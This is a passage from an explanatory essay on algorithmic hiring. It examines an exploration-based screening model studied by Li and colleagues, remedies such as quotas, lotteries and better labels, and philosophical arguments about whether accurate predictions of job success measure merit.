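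But a large vendor could also break the loop more easily than a single employer. If it served more than a quarter of employers and accepted unclear results from B on behalf of all of them, enough workers would train to make the change worthwhile. Its records would not support the change beforehand, because they would show that only 40% of B had trained but not that the vendor's own standard was part of the reason.

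## Can a different design break the loop?

A firm that never interviews people from a group can't find out that it has underrated them. The obvious remedy is to explore, interviewing some candidates to learn about groups the firm knows little about. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this on one company's records in *Hiring as Exploration* (Review of Economic Studies, 2026). Compared with the company's recruiters, a screening model that explored would have selected more than twice as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews, while a conventional model would have selected fewer than half as many. Both models also seemed better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire.

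The Fortune 500 company was filling jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019, about 200 per opening. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without meeting them, and the company hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. Interviews take up skilled employees' time, so the company had a commercial reason to want a better screen.

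### A bonus for uncertainty

Both models start from the same estimate of the chance that the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. Li and colleagues fitted this estimate to data on the 2,617 applicants from 2016 and 2017 whom the company had interviewed. The features covered education, work history, referrals, race and gender. The models then went through 39,947 later applications in rounds of 100, picked as many people as the recruiters had, and were retrained after each round.

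The standard model picks the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploration model adds a bonus:

score(*x*) = *p*(*x*) + 1.96 × *B*(*x*)

*B*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *x̄*)′ *V*<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − *x̄*)]

*V* = Σ (*x<sub>j</sub>* − *x̄*)(*x<sub>j</sub>* − *x̄*)′

Here *x* is the list of the applicant's features, *p*(*x*) is the predicted chance, *x̄* is the average person in the training data, and *V* measures how much the people in that data vary. The bonus *B* is large for someone who differs from the average in a way that few people in the data do. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence interval, so the score is roughly the highest plausible estimate given the data.

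The calculation is easy to do by hand with a single feature. Suppose the company has interviewed 900 people with statistics degrees and hired 126 of them (14%), and has interviewed 100 people with philosophy degrees and hired 8 (8%). Let *x* be 1 for philosophy and 0 for statistics. Then *x̄* is 0.1, and *V* is 100 × 0.9² + 900 × 0.1² = 90. One applicant of each kind now applies:

Philosophy: 0.08 + 1.96 × 0.9/√90 = 0.08 + 0.186 = 0.266

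Statistics: 0.14 + 1.96 × 0.1/√90 = 0.14 + 0.021 = 0.161

The standard model ranks the statistician above the philosopher, and the exploration model reverses that order. If the company then interviews 300 more philosophers, the result depends on how well they do.

| | Predicted chance, philosophy | Bonus, philosophy | Score, philosophy | Score, statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 8% | 0.186 | 0.266 | 0.161 |
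| After, if the company hires 24 of the 300 | 8% | 0.082 | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| After, if the company hires 60 of the 300 | 17% | 0.082 | 0.252 | 0.176 |

In the second row, the results confirm the model's low estimate, and it goes back to selecting statisticians. In the third, the results reveal a good source of staff that the standard model would have kept passing over.

### Whom the models picked

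| | All applicants | Recruiters' picks | Standard model's picks | Exploration model's picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share the company would hire | Unknown | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

The exploration model gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger bonuses on average, although it wasn't programmed to seek diversity. This was partly because they were rarer in the data and partly because of other features correlated with their race or ethnicity. In the 2020 version of *Hiring as Exploration*, work history accounted for more of the variation in bonuses than demographics did. Exploration helped women less, because men varied more in other ways, such as geography and education, and received larger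 bonuses as a result.

The exploration model did not bring the groups' selection rates closer to equality. The shares in the table imply that recruiters selected Black and Hispanic applicants at 0.60 times the rate of White applicants, and the standard model at 0.22 times. The exploration model selected White applicants at 0.63 times the rate of Black and Hispanic applicants, and Asian applicants at 0.40 times that rate. These figures pool many jobs, so they can't establish adverse impact in any one of them, but they do show that the exploration model would have given Asian applicants about 320 fewer of the roughly 2,300 interviews than the recruiters did.

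The company would also need more interviews with the exploration model than with the standard one. To make 100 hires at the estimated rates, it would need about 370 instead of 310, still far fewer than the roughly 1,000 it needed with its recruiters.

### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The recruiters had rejected many of the people the models picked, so nobody knows whether the company would have hired them. Li and colleagues dealt with this problem, known as selective labels, in three ways.

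The first was to look only at the 2,275 later applicants who did get an interview. They trained another model to imitate the recruiters, then compared the top half of its ranking with the top half of the exploration model's. The company had hired 17% of the applicants who were only in the exploration model's top half, and 6% of those who were only in the imitation model's. These are real outcomes, but the comparison may be unfair to the recruiters, whose main skill could be rejecting hopeless candidates before the interview.

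The second method produced the estimates of 32% and 27%. It uses each interviewed person to represent similar people whom the recruiters passed over. Suppose a model picks 100 applicants with one profile, and recruiters interviewed 10 of them and the company hired 2. The model also picks 20 applicants with another profile, and recruiters interviewed 10 of those and the company hired 3. Each interviewed person counts ten times in the first group and twice in the second, so the estimate is (2 × 10 + 3 × 2) / 120, or 21.7%.

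This works only if the recruiters chose more or less blindly among people with the same profile. If they had picked the best 10 of the 100, the estimate would be too high. Li and colleagues argue that recruiters had little private information, because the company's software reduces each application to a fixed set of fields and usually leaves out the cover letter. They could also test this, because applications went to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. The company did not hire a larger share of the strict recruiters' picks, as it should have if recruiters could spot hidden promise.

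The third method, which allows for private information, uses marginal candidates, whom a lenient recruiter would interview and a strict one would not. The company hired 8.5% of marginal candidates with above-median exploration scores and 6.3% of those with below-median scores. For the standard model's scores, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Li and colleagues count this as support for both models, but their standard errors are large enough that either difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the models beat the recruiters therefore comes mainly from the first two methods, and the size of the advantage is uncertain.

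The third method gives a clearer result on race. Black and Hispanic people made up 4.5% of the marginal candidates whom the standard model scored highly and 13.9% of those it scored low, a gap too wide to be due to chance. For the exploration model, they made up 9.8% of those scored highly and 6.9% of those scored low, but chance could explain that difference.

### Hiding race and gender

An employer may not want a model that uses race, so Li and colleagues also ran the exploration model without race, ethnicity or gender. Black and Hispanic applicants then received 14% of the interviews, down from 24% with the full model. This was still more than the recruiters gave them and close to their share of applicants. The estimated share of applicants selected whom the company would hire fell slightly.

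The change was larger for White and Asian applicants. The Asian share of interviews rose from 43% to 63%, and the White share fell from 33% to 23%. When the model included race, Asian applicants' bonuses stayed small because being Asian was very common in the data. Without race, their less common schools and work histories made them look unusual. The full model had also put less weight on attending a top-ranked university for Asian applicants than for others, and the blinded model had to use the same weight for everyone.

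The blinded model selected White applicants at about 0.73 times the rate of Asian applicants, so removing race from the inputs created a new gap between groups while shrinking others. The model still had proxies for race, such as the region where an applicant had studied. An employer can truthfully say that its blinded model doesn't use race, but can't predict from this which groups will gain.

### A quota on the standard model

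Li and colleagues also kept race in the standard model and required its picks to match the racial mix of the applicants. The estimated share of picks whom the company would hire fell from 32% to about 10%, no better than the recruiters' record. They attribute the drop to the timing of the quota. Applications arrive continuously, so they applied the quota to each batch of 100 applicants, which meant choosing about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch. Such a rule takes a weak candidate from one batch and leaves out a strong one from the next. The exploration model could pick several Black or Hispanic applicants from one batch and none from another.

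That can't be the whole explanation. Under the quota, Black and Hispanic applicants received about 19% of the interviews. If the company had hired none of them, and the White and Asian picks had remained as good as before, its overall hiring rate would still have been about 26%. Most of the fall must therefore come from weaker choices among White and Asian applicants or from errors in the estimate. The result is a reason to be wary of rigid quotas over small batches, but it's poor evidence of how much this company's hiring rate would fall if it interviewed more Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploration model interviewed more of them than the quota required, with a much smaller estimated fall.

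### What happens when applicants change

The 2020 version of *Hiring as Exploration* included a third model, which used the standard approach but was never retrained. Such static models are common in commercial products. Black and Hispanic applicants made up less than 3% of its picks, compared with about 5% for the same model with retraining and 23% for the exploration model. The company would hire an estimated 15% of the static model's picks, 30% of the retrained model's and 25% of the exploration model's. MIT Sloan quotes Li as warning that the standard approach risks "virtually eliminating" Black and Hispanic representation, a description that best fits the static model.

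The static and retrained models began with identical predictions, so retraining must have led the second to pick more Black and Hispanic applicants. In this case, learning from its own picks did not widen the gap, unlike in the worst theoretical loops, but the model still picked fewer of these applicants than the recruiters did.

The real data covered only 16 months, and neither the retrained model nor the exploration model showed much sign of learning in that time. The 2020 paper therefore simulated larger changes, which a 2024 version of *Hiring as Exploration* describes in detail. The simulation used real applicants with invented outcomes. One group's chance of being good enough to hire rose steadily during 2018, from its actual average to 100%, while the other groups' chances stayed the same. Because every applicant had an outcome, the models could learn from all their picks, as they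 would in real use.

When the improving group was Black applicants, the exploration model soon picked many more of them, at first because of the bonus and later because of the results. By the end it picked almost no one else. The retrained standard model detected the improvement much later because it had selected so few Black applicants for interviews, and a static model would never have detected it. When the improving group was White or Asian applicants, the standard model detected the improvement quickly because it was already selecting many people from those groups.

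Li and colleagues also simulated groups whose chances fell. The exploration model quickly lowered its predictions for Black and Hispanic applicants, but it kept selecting a few of them for interviews in case their chances changed. The company would pay for those interviews, and the candidates would spend time preparing for jobs that the model predicted they were unlikely to get.

### A wider search under the old standard

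The exploration model is designed to find people this company would hire, and the company still makes that decision as it always has. Interviewers grade candidates on technical skill, communication and cultural fit, and the hiring team votes. If they underrate Black candidates, the model's predictions will come to reflect that. The exploration bonuses shrink as data accumulate, so in the long run the model's picks depend on its predictions of those votes.

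In the earlier worked example, exploration would correct group B's score only if the supervisors were fair. The score stayed at 24% instead of the true 30% even after fair supervisors took over, because they had nobody from B to rate. Exploration would send them some people from B, and the score would rise to 30%. If the original, biased supervisors were still in charge, their ratings of those people would keep the score at 24%.

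The company's figures don't show which of these situations it is in. Black and Hispanic people made up 9.4% of those it interviewed in the later period, but less than 5% of those it hired over the whole period. This suggests it hired them from interviews at roughly half the rate of other candidates. Li and colleagues think the recruiters were choosing weaker Black and Hispanic applicants over stronger ones. Interviewers may also have held these candidates to a higher standard, or these candidates may have declined offers more often. An outcome that records only who was hired can't distinguish between these explanations, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' evaluations may be biased.

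The choice of label mattered even when the options sounded similar. When the models predicted whether a candidate would receive an offer, rather than receive and accept one, the Black and Hispanic share of their picks fell from 24% to 15% for the exploration model and from 4.2% to 1.2% for the standard model.

Job performance would be a more convincing test, but only 296 people in the training records had performance ratings. The analysis of ratings used 180 workers, and perhaps two dozen of them had the top grade. Workers scored highly by the imitation recruiter were less likely to have the top grade. The exploration model's scores weren't clearly related to ratings, but workers with higher scores were more likely to be promoted. This is weak evidence that recruiters were not passing over easy hires to find better workers. It can't show how the exploration model's more unusual picks would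 have performed, because everyone in the sample had already passed the company's old screen.

The retrospective design may also have exaggerated the gain in diversity. The exploration model could learn only from those of its picks whom recruiters had interviewed, so its uncertainty about people with rare backgrounds would stay high. It would therefore keep picking them for longer than a system in real use would. Li and colleagues found no decline in the Black and Hispanic share over the 16 months. They take this to mean that the new picks were doing well enough, but slow learning could also explain it.

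All of this evidence comes from one company, in jobs that require a degree. Li and colleagues found no reports of employers using exploration algorithms to hire. They also point out that the advantage may shrink if many employers adopt these algorithms, since the employers would compete for the same overlooked people. The paper does establish that better screening at this company did not require selecting as few Black and Hispanic applicants as the conventional model did. With the same records and the same definition of success, another scoring rule produced a very different list of applicants with similar estimated quality.

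### Other remedies and who pays for them

An employer could also leave the scores alone and change the rules for using them, or change what the model predicts.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal selection rates | Who gets the job or interview | Applicants from other groups who lose places, and the firm and the new hires if those hires fail |
| A diverse shortlist | Who reaches the interview | The candidate who would have had the last place on the list |
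| A partial lottery | Who reaches the interview | Higher-scoring applicants who lose places, and the firm, which interviews more people it won't hire |
| Better labels | What the model learns to predict | The firm that pays for the measurement, and the people who take the extra tests |

### Equal rates can help or harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what fairness rules do to a group after the decision. Their main example is lending. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, so a loan can leave the borrower worse off. The average change in a group's score is

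Δ*μ* = Σ *π*(*x*) *τ*(*x*) Δ(*x*)

where *π*(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, *τ*(*x*) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change in score for a borrower who starts at *x*.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 100. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. A loan changes their scores by an average of +35, +5 and −40 points respectively. The bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, so without outside constraints it lends only to the first 20 people, and the group's average score rises by 7 points.

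Now suppose the bank must lend to both groups at the same rate. If the other group's rate is 50%, the bank also lends to the 30 people in the middle, and the average gain increases to 8.5 points. If the other group's rate is 80%, the bank must lend to 30 of the people who will probably default, and the group's average falls by 3.5 points. Whether the rule helps therefore depends on how much more it requires the bank to lend.

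Liu and colleagues proved that equal selection rates in lending can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. A rule that lends to the same share of people who would repay in each group can also lead to any of these outcomes, but in some settings it avoids a decline that equal selection rates would cause. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never causes a decline. Simulations based on credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

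Similarly, in hiring, a person who takes an unsuitable job and loses it may end up worse off. But two assumptions in the basic version of the model make fairness rules look riskier than they might be in hiring. The first is that a rejected person's score doesn't change on average, whereas a rejected job applicant misses out on experience. The second is that the bank judges everyone correctly. Liu and colleagues found that when a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's ability to repay, fairness rules cause decline in fewer situations. Biased hiring records can create the same kind of error, so the case for equal rates is stronger when there is good reason to think a hiring model underrates a group.

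The paper considers only one round of decisions, so it doesn't show whether a rule would close a gap permanently. It also suggests an alternative rule, choosing the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's outcomes within a limit on lost profit. To do this, an employer would first need to know how a job changes the prospects of each kind of applicant.

### Shortlist rules

At Li's company, with about 200 applications and ten interviews per opening, a shortlist rule such as the Rooney Rule would probably have a modest effect. If each interview place had a 9.4% chance of going to a Black or Hispanic applicant, 37% of shortlists would include none. Requiring at least one would raise their share of interviews from 9.4% to about 13%. Recruiters would also choose the extra candidates, and recruiters' preferences poorly predicted whom this company hired.

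Komiyama and Noda use theory and simulation to argue for a temporary rule. Li and colleagues cite some field evidence that temporary interventions more generally can have lasting effects. Miller found that temporary affirmative action led to persistent gains in minority representation, and Whatley found something similar in firms that integrated after the First World War. Those policies changed whom firms hired, which is a stronger intervention than adding one name to a list.

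### Partial lotteries

A lottery is the simplest form of exploration. The firm gives most interviews to the highest scorers and fills the remaining slots at random from the other applicants. This gives the firm unbiased information about how people it would have rejected do in interviews, without needing a formula for who counts as unusual.

The drawback of choosing interviewees at random is that the company learns slowly about small groups. If the company in Li's study had filled 5% of its 2,275 later interviews this way, only about 15 of those 114 or so interviewees would have been Black or Hispanic. The exploration model picked about 550 Black or Hispanic applicants. If the company hired 3% of the people chosen at random, it would make three or four hires from those 114 interviews, compared with about 36 at the standard model's estimated rate.

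A firm can make a lottery less risky by drawing only from applicants with a reasonable score. Cowgill's experiment was in effect such a lottery, because it drew at random from the candidates whom the algorithm rated above a threshold. But a firm that uses a threshold still learns nothing about anyone below it, including people the model has badly underrated.

### Better labels

None of these ways of choosing whom to interview corrects for an unfair interviewer. To do that, the firm needs a different label, such as a work sample that people grade without knowing whose it is, or performance ratings from several supervisors.

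Selective employers will find it hard to collect enough ratings. The company in Li's study hired about 0.6% of its applicants, so rating everyone it hired from the 2016 and 2017 applicants would have covered only about 300 people. All of them would have passed the old screen, and their supervisors might share the interviewers' prejudices. Combining ratings with exploration would help correct for the old screen, but not for any prejudice in the supervisors' ratings.

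Testing every applicant would produce far more data and avoid selective labels, but only if people take the test. Most people invited to the AI interview in Aka and colleagues' experiment never completed it. Applicants with less free time may be the most likely to drop out, and the new records would then leave out some of the people the firm was trying to learn about.

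## Is a good prediction of job success a measure of merit?

Suppose an employer has found fair supervisors, collected ratings of people from every group and trained a model whose scores are accurate for all of them. Of the applicants who score 70%, seven in ten would do well in the job, whatever their race, sex or family income. Average scores still differ between groups, because the groups have had different schools, contacts and earlier jobs. The employer could defend the ranking like this:

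1. Merit for a job is expected performance in it.
2. The model measures expected performance.
3. So applicants with higher scores merit the job more.

If this argument is sound, the Inevitability claim may still be true, but it is a much weaker criticism, because the past disparities that the model presents as merit would have become real differences in merit for this job.

### Performance at what?

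The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Merit and Justice* (2000) that the definition of merit depends on which results a society values. Actions have merit because of the good they do, and people disagree about what is good. Suppose a hospital must choose between two surgeons. One would perform more operations a year, and the other would persuade more patients from poor districts to come in early. Two equally accurate models could rank them in opposite orders if one predicted operations and the other predicted early visits. Sen added that if a society values equality, a decision that reduces inequality has some merit for that reason.

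An employer can reply that it only wants to fill a job. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson's definition of merit in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) suits this reply. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Eidelson defines merit as the attributes that serve the purpose that justifies having an unequal position. Steady hands are merit in a surgeon because people need operations. This definition narrows Sen's question but does not remove it, since someone must still say what the position is for.

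Even with an agreed purpose, the applicant with more merit may not be the one who would perform better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) gives the example of Daryl and John, who apply to a widget factory. Daryl is more skilled, faster and more careful, but the factory is full of racists who dislike Daryl's race, so Daryl would make fewer widgets per hour than John. An employer choosing by expected performance would hire John. According to the entry, Daryl still has more merit, and anyone who prefers John should admit to having reasons for hiring the less meritorious applicant.

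Customers can cause the same problem. If racist customers buy more from a saleswoman of their own race, her race raises her sales. Few people would call her race a merit, though most would call being personable one. Beauty is harder to classify, and philosophers have no agreed test for such cases. A model trained on sales figures would give applicants higher scores for all three, to the extent that its features revealed them. The premise that merit is expected performance therefore needs to be limited to performance that comes from an applicant's own relevant abilities.

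In *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, the sociologist Michael Young (1958) imagined a country that had settled on a single answer to Sen's question. The narrator, a complacent sociologist of the 2030s, explains that talent was once spread almost evenly across the social classes, but that schools and employers have since moved talented people up and left everyone else in the lower classes. The formula I + E = M (intelligence plus effort equals merit) decides each person's place in society (Donovan, 2006). Young meant the book as a warning. In *Down with meritocracy* (Young, 2001), he complained that Tony Blair had taken up the word "meritocracy" without realising the danger.

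Young's satire targets a society in which one measure of ability decides almost everything, so that people who do badly on it are judged to have no merit of any kind. It doesn't refute the employer's argument, because the tests in his Britain may well find the people who perform best.

### What the score measures

Personnel psychologists judge a hiring test by its criterion validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and a later measure of success, called the criterion. Validity is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. A high validity shows that the test predicts the criterion, but not that the criterion reflects ability.

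Ratings, length of stay and promotion depend partly on how a workplace treats people. Women may leave sooner if their managers give them dull work, and promotion may depend on a senior colleague's recommendation.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that changes the facts being recorded. Sexist managers who underrate good workers create false records, while unequal schools create real differences in skill that appear in accurate records. Daryl's widget count is hard to place in either category because the count is correct, yet he is skilled enough to outperform John elsewhere. Checking the records would reveal no error, but testing both applicants away from the factory floor could.

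Outsiders have seldom been able to check what commercial tools measure. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) writes that vendors of hiring tools have allowed audits for bias but, as far as he knows, never independent audits of validity. Journalists who tested the video-interview tool Retorio got much higher scores for the same video after digitally adding a bookshelf or glasses. Cowgill's experiment does provide some evidence of validity, since the people it added to the workforce were more productive, though lines of code are a crude measure of productivity.

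A model can also be accurate for every group and still be wrong about individuals. In the earlier example of the university degree, the employer missed 240 of group B's 300 able applicants. If the model also used each applicant's group, its scores could be accurate within both groups, but an employer with 400 interviews would still choose the same people and miss the same 240. The employer could fairly say that it had no way to identify them and that it chose the applicants most likely to be able. But those 240 people had the ability the job required and lacked only a way to show it, so their low rank doesn't reflect low merit.

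Eidelson thinks something similar happens to disadvantaged groups in general. The best performers from these groups tend to have less in common with other top performers. They therefore make up an even smaller share of the people a model can predict will do best than of the people who actually would.

### The case for hiring by prediction

Defenders of prediction can accept all this and point to the alternatives. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, put the criterion validity of structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, at 0.42. They put unstructured interviews at 0.19. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, an employer that hires the top tenth of applicants can expect their performance to exceed the average applicant's by

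1.75 × validity

standard deviations. That is 0.74 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones. About a fifth of the people hired through the structured interview would still perform worse than the average applicant, but the employer, its customers and most of its staff would be better off than with an informal chat.

These estimates are weakened by their usual reliance on supervisors' ratings, which researchers have only for people who were hired. Older reviews put the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues reduced it to 0.31, largely because earlier researchers had over-adjusted for the missing ratings. The revision helps the defence in one respect, because structured interviews now look more valid than mental tests and also show much smaller gaps between Black and White applicants. Better prediction therefore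 need not mean wider disparities.

Philosophers add that hiring by merit is a matter of justice as well as productivity. David Miller, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that it brings people's rewards closest to their contributions. The best-qualified candidate has a legitimate complaint if an employer passes them over, because they can't earn what their contribution would be worth. George Sher argues that selecting people for their abilities treats them as agents whose efforts can make a difference. Both arguments give a reason against nepotism that doesn't depend on profits.

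Sher's argument fits some predictions better than others, though. It fits a scored work sample, which judges what the applicant can do. Marking applicants down for a long commute, because distant workers tend to quit, might be just as accurate, but it judges them by where they live and doesn't treat them as agents in Sher's sense.

### Efficiency and desert

The word "merit" also changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. It can mean that an applicant would perform best, which gives the employer a reason to hire that person, or that the applicant deserves the job, which is a moral claim on the applicant's behalf. The sociologist Gordon Marshall and the philosopher Adam Swift describe a position in which placing people where they are most productive is good for everyone but doesn't give them what they deserve.

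The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a race in which blonde runners get a ten-second head start and one of them narrowly beats a brunette. Under the rules the blonde runner is entitled to the medal, but the brunette was faster and deserves it. An accurate stopwatch at the finishing line would not show who deserves the medal, because the finishing times would include the head start.

Thomas Mulligan, one of the firmest defenders of meritocracy, argues in *Justice and the Meritocratic State* that a just society gives people what they deserve by distributing jobs and income strictly on merit. But his theory also requires equal opportunity, so it doesn't show that the highest scorer deserves the job when some applicants had a head start. It is still a reason not to ignore ability, since meritocrats generally want to fix unequal opportunity at its source instead of giving preference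 to disadvantaged applicants later.

The employer's argument is therefore good advice about whom to hire, provided the criterion is sound. It doesn't show that the people hired deserve their jobs unless the groups had equal opportunities, which they didn't in the example.

### Can an accurate decision make an injustice worse?

An employer may have a moral reason to discount an accurate prediction. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, revives an idea from a 1969 US court case about a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. On this view, someone compounds an injustice when they take the injustice or its effects as a reason for acting and so worsen its harm.

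The clearest example in Hellman's later paper is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner abused her. Abuse raises her risk of dying, so the higher price is accurate, but it adds a financial harm to the original one. Hellman extends the idea to hiring with the example of Aliyah, who lacks skills that employers want and whose school was underfunded because the authorities distributed money unjustly. An employer that rejects her for lacking those skills did not cause the injustice and bears less responsibility than the state. But it chose its hiring criteria knowing that schools are unequal, and its decision extends the harm.

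Hellman's principle gives the employer a reason to favour Aliyah, but the need for skilled staff may outweigh it. It might change the decision only in close cases, where a victim of injustice is slightly less qualified than a rival. The employer needn't be certain that injustice explains Aliyah's weaker skills, but the stronger the evidence that it does, the stronger the reason to favour her.

Eidelson accepts that the insurer's conduct is troubling but denies that Aliyah's employer does anything similar. The insurer uses the abuse itself, which may suggest that it finds the abuse acceptable. An employer who wants skilled workers would want them even in a perfectly just society. Eidelson compares the employer to a parole board that uses a personality test for violent tendencies. A prisoner may have developed these tendencies because of childhood abuse, but the board cares only about the tendencies.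 It owes him what it owes any equally dangerous prisoner who is as badly off and no more to blame.

We may owe special consideration to people who are badly off through no fault of their own. Eidelson agrees, but points out that this applies to victims of bad luck as well as victims of injustice, so it doesn't support a separate duty not to compound injustice. Hellman suspects that their disagreement comes down to differing intuitions, and leaves open whether employers should also avoid compounding misfortune.

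The disagreement affects which of a model's features look suspect. Past job performance would predict future performance even if nobody had ever suffered discrimination, so on Eidelson's view using it does not exploit an injustice. A postcode that predicts skill only because segregated neighbourhoods have worse schools is closer to the insurer's case, and both writers have grounds to object to using it.

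Eidelson's own objection to predictive hiring concerns its future effects. Inequality does extra damage when it follows race or gender. It feeds stereotypes that give people reason to act as the stereotypes predict, as in Coate and Loury's model, and it concentrates disadvantage in families and neighbourhoods. Hiring the best performers will usually perpetuate this inequality, because people who have had fewer opportunities are less likely to be among them. The objection would apply even if the employer knew everyone's future performance with certainty and no one had wronged the group in the past.

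This view has two consequences that some people will find hard to accept. First, a remedy is justified only if it works, so if a lower standard would put people into jobs where they fail and end up worse off, the objection may support keeping the original standard. Second, rejected applicants have no special complaint about what the employer did to them. They have a claim because hiring them would help break the pattern. Hellman's theory gives Aliyah a complaint of her own, but unlike Eidelson's, it can't explain what is wrong with an unnecessary height requirement that excludes most women, since women are not shorter because of injustice.

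### Fairness tests that take merit for granted

Common statistical tests of fairness cannot detect the problem that Eidelson describes. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, examine predictive parity, the requirement that the people an employer hires perform equally well on average in every group:

E[*M* | hired, group A] = E[*M* | hired, group B]

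Here *M* is merit, defined as whatever the decision-maker wants, such as productivity. They show that if *M* is either 0 or 1, and an employer can predict it perfectly and simply maximises profit, its hiring always satisfies this test. This is because everyone the employer hires has *M* = 1, so the average is 1 in both groups, however few people it hires from one of them.

Better prediction can therefore make hiring fairer by this test while making outcomes less equal. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 40 in B would perform well, and that hiring someone is profitable if their chance of performing well exceeds 30%. The first two rows of the table follow Kasy and Abebe's example, with numbers added. The last two differ only in limiting the employer to 100 jobs.

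| Jobs | What the employer can see | Hired from A | Hired from B | Predictive parity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | Only the group | 100 | 100 | No, 60% against 40% |
| No limit | Each person's performance | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| 100 | Only the group | 100 | 0 | Nobody from B to compare |
| 100 | Each person's performance | 60 | 40 | Yes |

If the number of jobs is unlimited, 100 people lose work under perfect prediction and a gap opens between the groups. Most employers have a limited number of jobs, and when there are only 100, perfect prediction moves 40 of them to group B. Prediction can therefore increase or reduce inequality between groups, depending on what it replaces.

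Kasy and Abebe also tried perfect prediction on data from a criminal risk score. Compared with the actual scores, it left the estimated gap in average jail time between Black and White defendants almost unchanged, at about 23 days, but it widened the range of jail time for the middle half of defendants from 25 days to 60. Their objection therefore seems stronger for inequality between individuals than for inequality between groups.

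They acknowledge that their criticism doesn't apply to every test. The four-fifths rule, for instance, compares selection rates without measuring merit, and an employer that hired 60 from A and 40 from B would fail it. Their wider complaint is about who chooses *M*. Employers usually do, and a test that takes their choice as given can't be used to question it. This relates to Sen's point about which results should count.

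### An unpaid internship

These positions are easiest to compare when an unfair advantage produces real skill. Suppose 100 well-off and 100 poorer students are equally talented, and each has a 50% chance of doing well in a certain job. An unpaid internship raises that chance to 70%. Eighty of the well-off students take it, and none of the poorer students can afford to. A company with 80 jobs then trains an accurate model, which predicts a 70% chance of success for the former interns and 50% for everyone else.

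If the company hires the 80 interns, 56 of them will do well, compared with 40 if it hires 80 people without the internship. The interns learned something useful, so the problem is not a biased label. They have more merit by Eidelson's definition, and Miller would say that an intern who loses the job to a less skilled applicant has grounds for complaint.

Some of the interns surely worked hard, but they don't deserve the job more in Mulligan's sense, because the poorer students had no chance to put the same effort into the same training. Under his theory, the unpaid internship is more clearly unjust than the hiring decision, and the natural remedy is to pay interns.

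Hellman would want to know why the poorer students are poor. If employers discriminated against their parents, the company would be compounding an injustice by rejecting the students. If their families were merely unlucky, her principle may not apply. The company would also be in a different position if it had run the internship itself, because it would have helped create the disadvantage it later held against applicants.

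Eidelson would look at who gets the jobs. If most of the well-off students are White and most of the poorer ones are Black, hiring the interns helps keep good jobs within the same group. If the two groups differ only in income, the objection is weaker, though concern for people who are worse off remains. Predictive parity would not help here. A company that could predict perfectly and hired everyone who would do well would take 66 of the well-off students and 50 of the poorer ones. Everyone hired would succeed, so the company would satisfy predictive parity even though it selected poorer students at 0.76 times the rate of well-off students.

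The choice of criterion might matter more than any of this. Suppose the internship helps only in the first year, and new staff stay for four. Interns then lead by 20 points on first-year success, but by only 5 on average over the four years. Both predictions are accurate, but a 5-point lead is small enough for Hellman's principle to be decisive, and for the company to remove cheaply with some training.

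### What "reify" adds to "reproduce"

A company that hires the 80 interns reproduces a disparity, whatever it believes about them. Xiao's stronger word, "reification", also covers how people understand the ranking, because Xiao argues that scoring obscures the privilege an advantage came from.

Two companies could hire the same 80 interns and explain the choice differently. One tells its managers that these applicants are ahead because they could afford training that others couldn't. The other calls them its most talented applicants. Both companies reproduce the disparity, but only the second reifies it, by treating the result of expensive summer training as a personal quality of the applicants. The first company has an obvious reason to consider paying its interns, while the second has been given no reason to think that anything needs to change.

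This mistake lies in how people interpret an accurate model's scores, since a score of 70% doesn't indicate why someone is likely to do well. But people may make it more easily when the model is accurate. When a label is biased, critics can point to good workers whom the model underrated. In the internship case there is no such error, so critics have to argue from the history behind the scores.

People can also reify a disparity without a computer. Young's narrator looks back on an England where sons inherited their fathers' work and nobody pretended to select for talent. Inheritance reproduced inequality openly, but people could still make it seem part of the natural order, as in the hymn the narrator quotes, where God made the rich man and the poor man "high and lowly, and ordered their estate".

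## Do people accept an algorithm's ranking as fair and deserved?

People generally object when an algorithm discriminates, though they get less angry than when a recruiter does. People who screen résumés with a biased model's advice tend to follow that advice. Neither response means they think the rejected applicants deserved to lose, and researchers have rarely tested whether people believe this.

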